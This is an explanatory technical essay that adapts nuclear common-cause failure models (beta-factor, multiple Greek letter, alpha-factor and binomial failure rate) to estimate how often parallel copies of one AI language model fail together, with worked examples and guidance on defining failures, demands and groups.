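# Common-cause failure models applied to parallel copies of one AI model

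## Redundant components, shared causes and copies of one model

A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes two or more components fail close together in time. Engineers fit spare components to nuclear plants, spacecraft and chemical works so that a single breakdown does no harm, but a common-cause failure disables the spares along with the original. Nuclear risk analysts estimate how often this happens with three well-known models, called the beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models. People who deploy AI face a similar problem when they run several copies of one language model side by side. They sometimes hope that one copy will get right what another gets wrong, but every copy has the same learned parameters. Whether the nuclear models can describe such a group depends on how the copies fail together.

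### Redundancy

A hypothetical plant has two cooling-water pumps but needs only one. Each pump fails on one in 100 demands, which are occasions when the plant calls on the pumps to work. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines two items' failures as independent if learning that one has failed doesn't change the probability that the other fails. If the pumps fail independently, both fail on 1/100 × 1/100 of demands, or one in 10,000. If every pump failure instead comes from a blockage in the water intake they share, both fail on one demand in 100, as often as a single pump would, so the second pump adds no reliability.

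Real pairs of pumps lie between these extremes, and even a small proportion of shared failures can make losing both pumps much more likely. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such causes alone defeat the pair about once in 1,000 demands, ten times the independent figure. A third pump would cut the independent figure to one in a million, but it would not reduce the one in 1,000 if the same causes disable it too.

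The effect of a shared cause also depends on the success criterion, which is the number of components that must work for the system to work. The table gives the failure probability of a system with three of these invented pumps.

| Pumps that must work | Pumps fail independently | One cause always takes all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 of 3 | about 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
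| 3 of 3 | about 3 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The bottom row shows the opposite pattern from the other rows. When the plant needs all three pumps, it has no redundancy, and failures that coincide cause fewer failed demands than failures that occur one at a time. Dependence therefore makes the system less reliable only under some success criteria.

Dependence can also be negative. Rausand gives the example of two machines that shake or heat each other. While one is down for repair, the other runs in better conditions and is less likely to fail. Risk analysts mostly worry about positive dependence, where one failure makes another more likely.

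### What counts as a common-cause failure

The models belong to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method in which analysts break an accident into basic events, give each a probability and combine them. For common-cause failures in nuclear PRA the standard guide is NUREG/CR-5485, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1998. It sets four criteria for a common-cause event:

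1. Two or more components fail or degrade. A defect that comes to light in a test counts, and so does one that would have stopped the component if a demand had come.
2. The failures fall within a period short enough to put the success of the mission in doubt.
3. They result from a single shared cause and coupling mechanism.
4. Each failure lies inside the boundary that the analysts have drawn around the component.

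The boundary prevents double counting. A pump that stops because the plant has lost electric power has not failed in this sense, because the analysis treats the power supply as a separate event. The time condition is looser than "simultaneous" suggests. Rausand describes gas detectors in a production room where the humidity has risen. All of them become more likely to fail, but the failures may occur far apart in time. Whether they count as one common-cause event depends on the time window the analyst has chosen.

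Industries disagree about how severe the outcome must be for an event to count as a common-cause failure. IEC 61511, the process-industry standard that Rausand quotes, counts only failures of several channels that lead to the failure of the whole system. The nuclear definition he quotes has no such condition, so two failed pumps out of four count as a common-cause event even if the other two kept the core cool. The nuclear definition is more useful for estimating probabilities because it includes partial failures in the data.

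Common-cause failure does not include cascades, in which one component fails and shifts its load to its neighbours, which then fail under the strain. The equivalent among copies of a model would be one copy reading another's wrong answer and adopting it. The two kinds of failure may look the same from outside, with every copy wrong, but in a cascade the error spreads between copies, while in a common-cause failure it reaches each copy from the same source.

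Rausand explains common-cause failures by a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic cause of an item's failure that, if corrected, would prevent a recurrence. The coupling factor is the property that makes several items susceptible to the same root cause. For example, a badly written maintenance procedure is a root cause, and having one crew apply it to every pump is a coupling factor. Rausand says that looking for coupling factors amounts to looking for similarities, and he lists typical ones, including the same design, hardware, software, procedures, environment and location.

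Redundant components can remain coupled even when designers deliberately make them different. Some reactors drive one emergency feedwater pump with an electric motor and another with a steam turbine, so that no single drive fault can stop both. The two kinds of pump can still have other parts in common, such as packing. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's risk analysts, records that the packing failed in pumps of both kinds at the Sequoyah plant in 1998.

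Some causes of failure are also more likely than others to affect several components. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the events in the NRC's failure data by cause and compared how often each type of failure event affected more than one component. Their starting estimates were about 50 percent below the all-cause figure for faults internal to a component, such as wear, 40 to 80 percent above it for errors of design, manufacture or installation, and two to three times the all-cause figure for environmental causes. Wear usually disables one component at a time, whereas a design error is present in every unit built to that design.

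A common-cause group is a set of components that an analyst judges could fail from the same cause, and its size is written *m*. NRC analysts usually limit a group to redundant components of one system, partly because the data come in that form. The usual models require every member of a group to have the same failure probability, so when a plant's backup diesel generators differ enough to need separate failure data, the NRC generally puts them in separate groups. It acknowledges that this understates the risk, because the two kinds of generator may still share maintenance practices and surroundings.

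An analyst can model some shared causes explicitly, as separate events with their own probabilities. In Rausand's example, two pressure sensors read from one tap in a pipe. Solids can plug the tap, or a technician can miscalibrate both sensors, and the analyst can enter each of these as its own event. The analyst combines the remaining shared causes, which are too many or too obscure to list, into one event and models it with a beta factor or a related method.

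### What copies of a model share

A language model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. An instance, or copy, is one running session of the model. Each copy has its own context and random draws but uses the same weights as the others. A single set of weights loaded in memory can serve many copies at once.

Copies usually share more than their weights, because an operator tends to give them all the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text), the same tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and the same surrounding software. In Rausand's terms, they have the same design, software, procedures and interfaces. Two pumps from one production line also have much in common, but each has its own castings and bearings and wears at its own pace. Weights do not wear and faithful copies have no manufacturing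 variation, so any flaw that training left in one copy is in all of them.

Three things can still differ:

- **The input.** Copies may work on different tasks, or on differently worded versions of one task.
- **The context.** This is all the text a copy has before it when it answers, including the conversation so far, retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls. Two copies that start from the same request can drift apart as these accumulate.
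- **The random draw.** A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Operators can turn the randomness down. At the lowest setting the software always takes the most probable fragment, and copies with the same context give nearly identical answers.

Fresh random draws add some variation between copies of a model, but only a limited amount. A new draw can correct a copy's error if the weights made that wrong answer improbable, but if they make it almost certain, even a tenth draw will most likely give the same wrong answer.

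People run copies in parallel for different purposes, and the purpose determines the success criterion. Some have three copies answer the same question and take the majority answer, which requires at least two of the three to be right. Others have one copy check another's work, so an error gets through only if the first makes it and the second misses it. This arrangement is the closest to the two pumps and the most vulnerable to a shared blind spot. Many operators want more work done and give each copy a different task, which leaves no spare. By the logic of the table's bottom row, coincident failures then do not raise the chance that something goes wrong, but a fault that would have spoiled scattered tasks, one in a hundred, may spoil a whole batch at once.

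Digital control systems in the nuclear industry have a similar problem, because their redundant channels may run the same program. Ma and colleagues class the joint failure of redundant software with the same function as an ordinary common-cause failure. They distinguish it from the case where one digital controller fails and disables several pumps or valves that depend on it, which an analyst should model explicitly. The same distinction applies to copies of one AI model. An analyst can explicitly model an outage of the search engine that all the copies call, but can't do the same for a misconception in the weights, because nobody has a list of the misconceptions.

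### Where the models came from

Common-mode failure, as engineers then called it, entered nuclear risk assessment with the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) of 1975. Its numbers drew criticism at once. In *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, Stott, Britton and colleagues quote a Rand Corporation reviewer who called the validity of the procedure for setting them "extremely weak". Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model the same year. It needs one parameter for shared causes and allows for no outcome between one component failing and the whole group failing. The multiple Greek letter model added parameters for partial failures, and the alpha-factor model recast these in a form that analysts can estimate by counting events. Stott and colleagues date both models to 1985, though analysts more often cite a 1983 report for the first and a 1987 paper for the second. The NRC and the Electric Power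 Research Institute gathered the methods into a joint guide in 1988, which NUREG/CR-5485 updated ten years later. NASA, which had resumed PRA after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, later required alpha factors in its Constellation programme. Today the NRC uses the alpha-factor model in its own plant models, and plant operators typically use that or the multiple Greek letter model. The NRC still sees a place for the beta factor where data are scarce or a simple treatment will do. Elsewhere the beta factor remains the usual choice. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call it the de facto model because IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, covers it.

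### Two difficulties with copies

Shared failures are the exception in nuclear hardware. Ma and colleagues estimate that about 1 percent of events in which motor-driven pumps fail to start involve exactly two pumps. For copies of a model, the shared fraction of failures may be close to one, at least when the copies receive the same input and the operator has turned the randomness down. The same arithmetic applies, but the more useful result is the share of failures that a second copy removes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a copy fails on one task in 100. If 90 percent of its failures are shared, a pair of copies fails together on about 9 tasks in 1,000; if 99 percent are shared, on about 9.9. The difference matters little to an analyst who wants only the pair's failure probability. It matters a lot to an operator deciding whether to pay for the second copy, which removes a tenth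 of the failures in the first case and a hundredth in the second. A single number may also be inadequate, since the shared fraction could be high on some questions and low on others.

The other difficulty is a lack of evidence. Nuclear analysts estimate their parameters from decades of reported failures, and new data are becoming scarce even for them. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events at US plants in 1997–2001 and 13 in 2017–2020. No comparable record exists for copies of a model, showing how many demands a group faced and how many copies failed on each. Such a record may not accumulate with time either, because developers replace a language model within a year or two and may revise its system prompt far more often, whereas the current nuclear estimates pool fifteen years of data on equipment that changes slowly. However, an analyst can give a model the same demand thousands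 of times at little expense, which is impossible with a diesel generator, so deliberate testing has to provide much of the data that operating history provides for pumps.

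## How the three models divide a failure probability

The beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models sort a component's failures by how many other components fail in the same event. They build on the simpler basic parameter model, which assigns a separate probability to events of each size. Stott and colleagues class the three as re-parameterisations of that model because each keeps the component's total failure probability and expresses the other parameters as ratios. A group of three components is large enough to show how the models differ.

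### Events that fail one, two or three components

Call the components A, B and C. On a demand, A can fail by itself, with B only, with C only, or with both. The models treat the components as interchangeable, so three probabilities cover all the possible events:

- Q_1 is the probability of an event that fails one specific component and no other.
- Q_2 is the probability of an event that fails two specific components, such as A and B, and spares the third.
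- Q_3 is the probability of an event that fails all three.

The word "specific" matters in the arithmetic. Three components form three pairs, so an event that fails some pair, no matter which, has probability 3Q_2. Component A belongs to two of those pairs, and its total failure probability is therefore

Q_t = Q_1 + 2Q_2 + Q_3.

In a group of *m* components, component A belongs to C(*m*−1, *k*−1) of the possible sets of *k* components, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Q_t is therefore the sum of C(*m*−1, *k*−1) × Q_k over every *k* from 1 to *m*.

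The same three probabilities give the system's failure probability. If the system needs only one working component, it fails when a single event disables all three, when one event disables a pair and the third fails separately, or when all three fail separately. The failure probability for the other success criteria is calculated the same way.

| Components that must work | Probability that the system fails |
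|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Q_1³ + 3Q_1Q_2 + Q_3 |
| 2 of 3 | 3Q_1² + 3Q_2 + Q_3 |
| 3 of 3 | 3Q_1 + 3Q_2 + Q_3 |

These formulas contain two simplifications. They add the probabilities of different events without subtracting the overlap, which is accurate only when all the probabilities are small. They also leave out the case where one event makes A and B fail while another makes A and C fail. Stott and colleagues say that such combinations have "questionable validity", and that analysts can avoid them by defining the shared events as mutually exclusive.

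An analyst could in principle estimate Q_1, Q_2 and Q_3 directly by dividing the number of events of each size by the number of chances for them to occur. This is awkward with the nuclear database because, as Stott and colleagues explain, it records failures but not demands, so analysts have to reconstruct the demands from plant records and assumptions about testing. Using ratios eases the problem because the analyst can take Q_t from the plentiful reliability data on single components and use the scarcer data on shared failures only to decide how to divide Q_t.

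### The beta factor

The beta-factor model makes the crudest possible division. It assumes that every shared cause fails the whole group, so Q_2 is zero, and the beta factor β is the fraction of Q_t that comes from such causes:

Q_1 = (1 − β)Q_t, Q_2 = 0, Q_3 = βQ_t.

A system of three components that needs only one to work fails with probability ((1 − β)Q_t)³ + βQ_t. The invented pumps that shared one failure in ten had a beta factor of 0.1 and a Q_t of 0.01, so βQ_t is the failure probability of one in 1,000 that a third pump could not reduce. Extra pumps reduce only the first term, which is already below one in a million with three pumps.

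If a recorded event caused two of three components to fail, an analyst must either count it as a failure of all three or leave it out of the shared fraction, and both choices distort the result.

### The multiple Greek letter model

The multiple Greek letter model keeps the pairs by adding a second ratio. Its β is broader than the beta factor. It is the probability that, when a specific component fails, the cause also fails at least one other component. The new parameter γ is the probability that a cause which has failed two components also fails the third. In terms of the basic probabilities,

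β = (2Q_2 + Q_3) / Q_t and γ = Q_3 / (2Q_2 + Q_3).

Turning these round gives

Q_1 = (1 − β)Q_t, Q_2 = ½β(1 − γ)Q_t, Q_3 = βγQ_t.

The factor of one half appears because the probability that A fails with exactly one other component is split equally between B and C. If γ is 1, every shared failure affects the whole group, and the model reduces to the beta-factor model. The two models are also identical for a group of two, which has no third component for γ to describe. Each further component in the group adds another Greek-letter parameter.

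The parameters are easy to interpret but hard to estimate, because they are conditional on the failure of one specific component, while the records list events in the whole group. The NRC therefore has its analysts estimate alpha factors from the records and convert them into these parameters.

### Alpha factors

An alpha factor α_k is the fraction of failure events in the group that involve exactly *k* components. If the records hold n_1 events that failed one component, n_2 that failed two and n_3 that failed three, then

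α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + n_3).

The number of demands cancels out, which accounts for much of the model's popularity. Turning the fractions back into probabilities takes a little algebra. A single demand on the whole group produces some one-component event with probability 3Q_1, some two-component event with probability 3Q_2, and a three-component event with probability Q_3. The fractions are therefore

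α_1 = 3Q_1 / (3Q_1 + 3Q_2 + Q_3), α_2 = 3Q_2 / (3Q_1 + 3Q_2 + Q_3), α_3 = Q_3 / (3Q_1 + 3Q_2 + Q_3).

Now write α_t for α_1 + 2α_2 + 3α_3, the average number of components that fail per event. Solving for the basic probabilities gives

Q_1 = (α_1/α_t)Q_t, Q_2 = (α_2/α_t)Q_t, Q_3 = (3α_3/α_t)Q_t,

or, for a group of any size,

Q_k = [*k* / C(*m*−1, *k*−1)] × (α_k/α_t) × Q_t.

The numerator includes *k* because an event that fails three components adds to the failure probability of all three. Such events can therefore be a small fraction of the group's failure events but a much larger fraction of any one component's failures.

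This is the formula for non-staggered testing. The NRC's handbook has a different one, for staggered testing:

Q_k = [1 / C(*m*−1, *k*−1)] × α_k × Q_t,

which for three components gives Q_1 = α_1Q_t, Q_2 = ½α_2Q_t and Q_3 = α_3Q_t. For the same alpha factors, the non-staggered formula makes the failure of all three components almost three times as likely, provided that most events involve only one component.

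### Why the testing scheme matters

Most demands on a plant's standby equipment are tests, so the way crews test determines which failures get recorded. In non-staggered testing, crews test the whole group of components in one session. In staggered testing, they test each component at a different time, and test the others early only if the scheduled one fails.

A successful test of A rules out every event that involves A: its single failure, two pairs and the triple. The tests of B and C later in the cycle do the same for the events that involve them. Over a full cycle, staggered testing therefore gives larger events more chances to be detected.

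| Chances to detect an event in one round of tests on three components | One-component events | Two-component events | Three-component events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-staggered (all tested together) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Staggered (tested in turn) | 3 | 6 | 3 |

A staggered scheme gives triple failures three times as many opportunities per round to occur as a non-staggered scheme does. If each scheme records five triple failures over the same number of rounds, the staggered estimate of Q_3 should be a third as large. Non-staggered testing samples events in the group, while staggered testing samples the failures of one component, with the other components checked after each failure. A staggered alpha factor is therefore a fraction of one component's failure probability, and α_3 is Q_3/Q_t.

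Stott and colleagues derive the non-staggered formula from the definition of the alpha factors and argue that the staggered estimates contradict that definition. One complaint is that the staggered estimate of Q_t divides the number of events by the number of demands, which measures how often events happen rather than how often a component fails. This seems overstated, since a scheduled staggered test tries only one component and each failed test is one component failure. More broadly, though, they are right that the two schemes measure different quantities and that analysts use one symbol for both.

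Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, addresses this problem by defining the alpha factors separately for each testing scheme. He compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle exceeds a certain length depends on how the chord is drawn. His example is emergency diesel generators that fail to start. For generators in pairs, his data contain about 145 independent failures and one event that disabled both, so the double failure is 0.68 percent of events. It makes up 1.36 percent of a generator's failure probability if those counts came from non-staggered tests, and 0.68 percent if they came from staggered tests. Either of his definitions gives these same two results when used with its own formula. His table of final probabilities appears to leave out the factor *k* in the non-staggered formula,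 so its double-failure figures for that case are half what the formula gives.

Degonish can determine which scheme produced the failure records for diesel generators, because plant rules require crews to check the remaining generator within 24 hours of finding one inoperable. Failure records for most other equipment don't show which scheme produced them.

The non-staggered scheme fits copies of a model that receive the same input at the same time. One input tests each copy, each pair and the whole group exactly once, and the analyst can see how many copies failed. Degonish regards non-staggered tests as a good surrogate for an unplanned demand on every component, although crews never test the components at exactly the same instant. The difference in timing matters little for copies, because a copy doesn't wear out or get repaired while it waits for its turn.

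In this invented example, the staggered formula underestimates how often all three copies fail together. Three copies answer the same 1,000 questions. Exactly one copy is wrong on 30 of them, exactly two on 15 and all three on 20. The copies gave 30 + 30 + 60 = 120 wrong answers out of 3,000, so Q_t is 0.04. Of the 65 failure events, 20 involve all three copies, so α_3 is 0.308, and α_t is 1.846. The non-staggered formula gives Q_3 = 3 × 0.308 / 1.846 × 0.04 = 0.020, which matches the 20 questions in 1,000 that all three copies got wrong. The staggered formula gives 0.0123, which is more than a third too low.

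The staggered formula would instead suit an operator who checks one copy's answer to each question and runs the other two copies only when that answer is wrong. This routine always detects a question that all three copies get wrong, but has only a one in three chance of detecting a question that just one copy gets wrong. The operator's counts would contain too many triple failures relative to single ones, and the formula would correct for this.

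### Converting between the models

The alpha factors and the Greek letters describe the same Q_1, Q_2 and Q_3, so an analyst can convert one set into the other by substitution, though the conversion depends on the testing scheme. In the table, β and γ are the multiple Greek letter parameters for a group of three.

| Quantity | Staggered alpha factors | Non-staggered alpha factors |
|---|---|---|
| β | α_2 + α_3 | (2α_2 + 3α_3) / α_t |
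| γ | α_3 / (α_2 + α_3) | 3α_3 / (2α_2 + 3α_3) |
| α_1 | 1 − β | 6(1 − β) / (6 − 3β − βγ) |
| α_2 | β(1 − γ) | 3β(1 − γ) / (6 − 3β − βγ) |
| α_3 | βγ | 2βγ / (6 − 3β − βγ) |

An analyst who wants a plain beta factor normally takes β from this table and drops γ, and so assumes that every shared failure affects all the copies.

### A worked example with three components

NUREG/CR-5485 supplies generic alpha factors from 1998, averaged over many kinds of nuclear equipment, for analysts who have nothing more specific. For a group of three components, they are α_1 = 0.950, α_2 = 0.0242 and α_3 = 0.0258. About 95 percent of failure events therefore involve one component, and the rest are split almost evenly between those involving two components and those involving all three. In a hypothetical group, each component fails on one demand in 100, so Q_t = 0.01.

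Under the staggered formula the three probabilities are

- Q_1 = 0.950 × 0.01 = 0.0095
- Q_2 = ½ × 0.0242 × 0.01 = 0.000121
- Q_3 = 0.0258 × 0.01 = 0.000258

If the system needs only one working component, it fails with probability 0.0095³ + 3 × 0.0095 × 0.000121 + 0.000258, or about 2.6 in 10,000.

The non-staggered formula first needs α_t, which is 0.950 + 2 × 0.0242 + 3 × 0.0258 = 1.0758. Then

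- Q_1 = 0.950 / 1.0758 × 0.01 = 0.00883
- Q_2 = 0.0242 / 1.0758 × 0.01 = 0.000225
- Q_3 = 3 × 0.0258 / 1.0758 × 0.01 = 0.000719

The system now fails with a probability of about 7.3 in 10,000, compared with one in a million if the components failed independently. Shared causes account for only a few percent of the events, but they make the system hundreds of times more likely to fail. In both versions, Q_3 accounts for over 98 percent of the system's failure probability.

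The corresponding Greek-letter parameters are β = 0.05 and γ = 0.516 for the staggered case, and β = 0.117 and γ = 0.615 for the non-staggered case. The next table covers all three success criteria and adds a beta-factor model with the non-staggered β of 0.117. Its entries are system failures per 10,000 demands.

| Components that must work | Independent | Alpha factors, staggered | Alpha factors, non-staggered | Beta factor of 0.117 |
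|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.01 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 11.7 |
| 2 of 3 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 16.3 | 14.0 |
| 3 of 3 | 300 | 291 | 279 | 277 |

The beta-factor model, which analysts often describe as conservative, overstates the risk in the top row (11.7 failures against 7.3) because it treats every double failure as a triple one, but it understates the risk in the middle row. A double failure is enough to defeat a system that needs two of its three components. Double failures contribute 3Q_2 in the alpha-factor model, Q_2 for each pair. The beta-factor model replaces them with triple failures that contribute only 2Q_2, which keeps each component's failure probability the same. The middle row applies to three copies taking a majority vote if two wrong votes are enough to spoil the result.

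In the example, if A has failed, the probability that B and C have failed too is the system's failure probability divided by Q_t, or about 7 percent in the non-staggered case. If failures were independent, it would be one in 10,000. When NRC analysts assess the risk of a real event in which one component failed, they revise the probabilities of shared failure upwards in this way, and the agency warns that leaving them at their original values always understates the risk. Analysts also may not lower the figure again on the grounds that the other components later passed a test, since the others would usually pass even with a 7 percent chance of total failure.

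### Shocks and the binomial failure rate model

The binomial failure rate model describes how components come to fail together, while the beta, Greek letter and alpha models only count how many do. According to Stott and colleagues, Vesely derived it in 1977 from a more general model that Marshall and Olkin published in 1967. Components fail individually at a constant rate, and occasionally a shock hits the whole group. When one does, each component fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, so the number that fail follows a binomial distribution.

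NUREG/CR-5485 includes a version with a second kind of shock, called lethal, which fails every member of the group for certain. To put the model in terms of demands, let Q_I be the probability that a component fails on its own, μ the probability of an ordinary shock on a demand and ω the probability of a lethal one. For three components,

Q_1 = Q_I + μ*p*(1 − *p*)², Q_2 = μ*p*²(1 − *p*), Q_3 = μ*p*³ + ω.

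The binomial failure rate model has the same number of parameters for any group size, while the alpha-factor model needs a new factor for each added component. But an analyst cannot observe shocks directly. Stott and colleagues point out that a shock that causes no failures leaves no record. If *p*, the chance that an ordinary shock disables a given component, is one half, an eighth of the ordinary shocks to three components go unnoticed.

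More than one set of parameters in this model fits the values of Q_2 and Q_3 in the non-staggered example. Without lethal shocks, the values require an ordinary shock on about 16 demands in 10,000 and a *p* of 0.76. They also fit an ordinary shock on 18 demands in 10,000 with a *p* of 0.5, plus a lethal shock on about 5 demands in 10,000. Records from groups of three are not enough to distinguish the two sets, but their predictions diverge as the group grows. With ten components, the first set predicts total failure on about one demand in 10,000, and the second on about five.

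Of all these models, this one comes closest to how copies produce their answers. A difficult input acts as the shock. Each copy then makes its own random draw and fails with probability *p*. An input that every copy always gets wrong is a lethal shock. Analysts of copies also have an advantage over nuclear analysts, because they can rerun the same input many times and may find a shock that caused no failures the first time. The model's weakness is that it assumes a single value of *p*, although inputs differ in how often they make a copy fail.

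### Separate alpha factors for separate causes

The ordinary alpha-factor model pools failures from every cause. In *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, O'Connor and Mosleh proposed treating the causes separately, and the resulting method is called the causal alpha-factor model. According to *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026), it aims to produce more accurate risk models that explicitly account for why components fail.

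Each cause gets its own set of alpha factors. The pooled factor is their weighted average,

α_k = w_1α_k,1 + w_2α_k,2 + … ,

where w_1 is the fraction of failure events due to cause 1 and α_k,1 is the fraction of those events that involve exactly *k* components. A pooled factor can therefore change when no individual cause has become more or less likely to spread. It is enough for the mix of causes to change.

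Suppose, with invented figures, that three copies of a model produce 100 failure events. Eighty are careless slips, of which 1 percent affect all three copies, and 20 are misconceptions, of which 90 percent do, so the pooled α_3 is 0.188. If the developer then halves only the number of slips, 60 failure events remain and α_3 rises to 0.307, even though the new version fails less often and its misconceptions are no more likely to affect all three copies. An analyst who applied the old pooled factor to the new version would underestimate the fraction of its failures that all three copies share. With separate factors for slips and misconceptions, the analyst would only need to update the weights, which are the fractions of failures due to each cause.

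The NRC generally recommends against using causal factors in its event assessments, partly because the cause categories in its database don't correspond neatly to the lapses its inspectors find. For example, a setpoint that has drifted counts as a fault internal to the component, but the underlying lapse may be late maintenance. The factors also come only from past failures, so a design flaw that nearly always spreads but has rarely appeared in the data can look weakly coupled. The agency also worries that the starting estimates mix dissimilar components and failure modes. It allows causal factors in some sensitivity calculations, where an analyst varies an assumption to see how much the result changes.

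The objection about rare flaws applies fairly strongly to copies. A misconception that no test question has covered does not affect any factor, causal or pooled, but it may still cause every copy to fail the first time a user asks about it.

### What the models assume

All the standard formulas assume that the components are identical, so that they share one Q_t and every pair is equally likely to fail together. Plants meet this condition only roughly. For example, the NRC will put diesel generators from several manufacturers in one group. Copies with the same weights, prompt and settings meet it almost perfectly. But the demands on them vary, since one question may be far harder than the next, and a single set of ratios averages over all the questions.

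The formulas also assume that failures are rare. Adding overlapping probabilities causes negligible error when Q_t is 0.01, but language models often fail far more frequently on hard tasks. If three independent copies each fail on 30 percent of tasks, addition gives a 90 percent chance that at least one fails, but the true figure is 66 percent. Frequent failures also make common-cause failures harder to count. Nuclear analysts read the reports and judge whether two failures had the same cause. Someone who sees only that three copies were wrong cannot tell a shared cause from three separate mistakes. If the analyst counts every such case in Q_3, the terms Q_1³ and 3Q_1Q_2 count some of the coincidences again. An analyst with full results for the group can avoid the problem by calculating the all-fail probability directly from the counts, as in the example of the 1,000 questions.

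The third assumption is that ratios measured in one place hold in another. Nuclear analysts rely on it when they apply industry-wide alpha factors to a particular plant, but the NRC has found several problems with it. The agency says that starting from one generic set of factors for all equipment can make estimates too high or too low, and it plans to replace that set with separate ones for pumps, valves, strainers, diesel generators and other equipment. Ratios from within one reactor unit also transfer badly to similar equipment in neighbouring units. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, the agency found that only about 10 percent involved similar components across units. Until it has better estimates, it tells analysts to multiply the usual factors by 0.1 when they model failures shared between units. Stott and colleagues raise the same concern about spacecraft,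 because nuclear factors reflect the nuclear industry's testing practices. Analysts studying copies of an AI model would make the same assumption if they measured the ratios on one set of tasks, or on one version of the model, and applied them to another.

### When a simple beta factor will do

The American standard for nuclear probabilistic risk assessment lists the alpha-factor, basic parameter, multiple Greek letter and binomial failure rate models for its two more demanding levels of analysis, and mentions the beta-factor model only for the lowest level. The NRC's 2025 handbook still accepts the beta-factor model when information on common-cause failures is limited or unavailable, or when a simpler approach suits the purpose.

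Someone assessing copies of a new model will often lack such information. In that case, a beta factor is adequate for two copies, or for three when only one needs to be right, but not for a majority vote among three.

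## Defining the failure, the demand and the group

The parameters of common-cause models are ratios of event counts, so an analyst must first decide what to count. Standard practice settles most of those decisions for a pump, but for copies of an AI model the analyst has to make them afresh, and the same results can give a high or a low shared fraction depending on the choices. Suppose a company has three copies of one AI model review every proposed change to its software, and a single rejection blocks a change.

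### What behaviour counts as a failure

Analysts at the NRC sort malfunctions by severity. After a catastrophic failure, a component needs repair or replacement before it can work again. A degraded component still works, but perhaps too weakly to meet the success criterion. An incipient failure shows signs of a developing fault but has not noticeably reduced performance. Whether a malfunction counts as a failure depends on what the component has to do in the risk model. A pump that should deliver 600 gallons a minute and delivers 500 has not failed if 500 is enough. A diesel generator that takes 20 seconds to pick up its loads instead of 10 may violate the plant's rules, but it has not failed if 20 seconds is soon enough for the accidents in the model.

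The same test applies to the reviewing copies. A copy that rejects a harmful change for the wrong reason has succeeded if the company only wants harmful changes blocked, but it has failed if the programmers rely on its explanation to repair the fault.

The analyst also needs to separate different kinds of failure, as the NRC does with pumps that fail to start and pumps that start but then stop. A reviewing copy can approve a harmful change or reject a sound one. A harmful change gets through only if all three copies approve it, but any one copy can block a sound change. Stronger dependence between the copies therefore lets more harmful changes through and blocks fewer sound ones. An analyst who pooled both errors into one failure probability would miss these opposite effects.

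Three copies that vote on an open-ended question can also give three different wrong answers. All three have then failed, but no wrong answer has a majority, so the software can pass the question to a person. If only a wrong majority does harm, the analyst should count a joint failure only when at least two of the three copies give the same wrong answer.

When a component fails a test but works on later tries, and nobody can find the cause, the NRC tells its analysts to assume a recoverable failure that lasted for a suitable period, such as one test cycle. Failures that disappear on a retry are routine with a language model, since a fresh random draw may turn a wrong answer into a right one. The first answer still counts as a failure if the company would have acted on it, and a later success counts as a recovery only if the real system would have asked again.

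### What counts as one demand

For a copy that answers a single question, one input is one demand. Longer work is harder to divide into demands. An agent, meaning a copy that carries out a task over many steps using tools, resembles a generator that must start and then keep running. The NRC treats failure to start and failure to run as separate events and normally assumes that equipment must run for 24 hours. An analyst can likewise set a failure probability for each step of an agent's task or for the whole task. If a hypothetical agent fails on one step in 1,000, the steps are independent, and it cannot recover from a failure, it fails on 4.9 percent of 50-step tasks.

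The choice of unit also affects the shared fraction. Two agents with the same task may go wrong at different steps for unrelated reasons. This is a joint failure if the analyst counts tasks, but not if the analyst counts steps. The better unit is the one the success criterion refers to, normally the finished result that somebody will use.

Retries can inflate the failure count. NRC analysts may count several failures of one component in quick succession as a single failure if botched maintenance after the first caused the rest. Similarly, a copy that repeats its error when told to try again has failed once on that question, and the analyst should not count each attempt as a new demand.

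An input that goes to every copy is one demand on the whole group. If the copies work on different tasks, the analyst has to define a round, such as all the tasks that start in one hour, and count each round as one demand. A faulty system prompt could spoil every task in the round, but a misconception about tax law would spoil only the tasks that involve tax.

### How close together the failures must be

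Two pumps that fail a month apart rarely endanger a plant, because the crew can repair the first before the second fails. A flaw in an AI model's weights, however, remains until the developer changes the model, so whether copies' errors count as joint depends less on when they occur than on whether they affect the same decision. If three copies review the same software change, their errors are joint even if the last review comes a day after the first.

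For copies working on separate tasks, a reasonable window is the time the operator needs to notice a fault and stop the work. Suppose a bad system prompt makes a different copy fail in each of five successive hours, and the operator checks results every evening. With an hourly window, these count as five single failures and α_1 is 1, while with a daily window they count as one event of size five and α_1 is 0. The daily window is better because the operator had no chance to intervene between the failures.

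### Which copies form the group

Under the American standard for probabilistic risk assessment, analysts should consider four coupling factors when they form a common-cause group: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. According to the NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, no guidance exists on how to weigh these factors. The NRC's own rule is to group redundant components that share the same failure data.

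The NRC also wants each component kept in one group wherever possible, because overlapping groups count the same shared failures more than once. At one site with five diesel generators, the risk model contained seven overlapping groups. Under the revised guidance, each reactor's model has only one group, which contains that reactor's own generators and a backup for a total loss of power.

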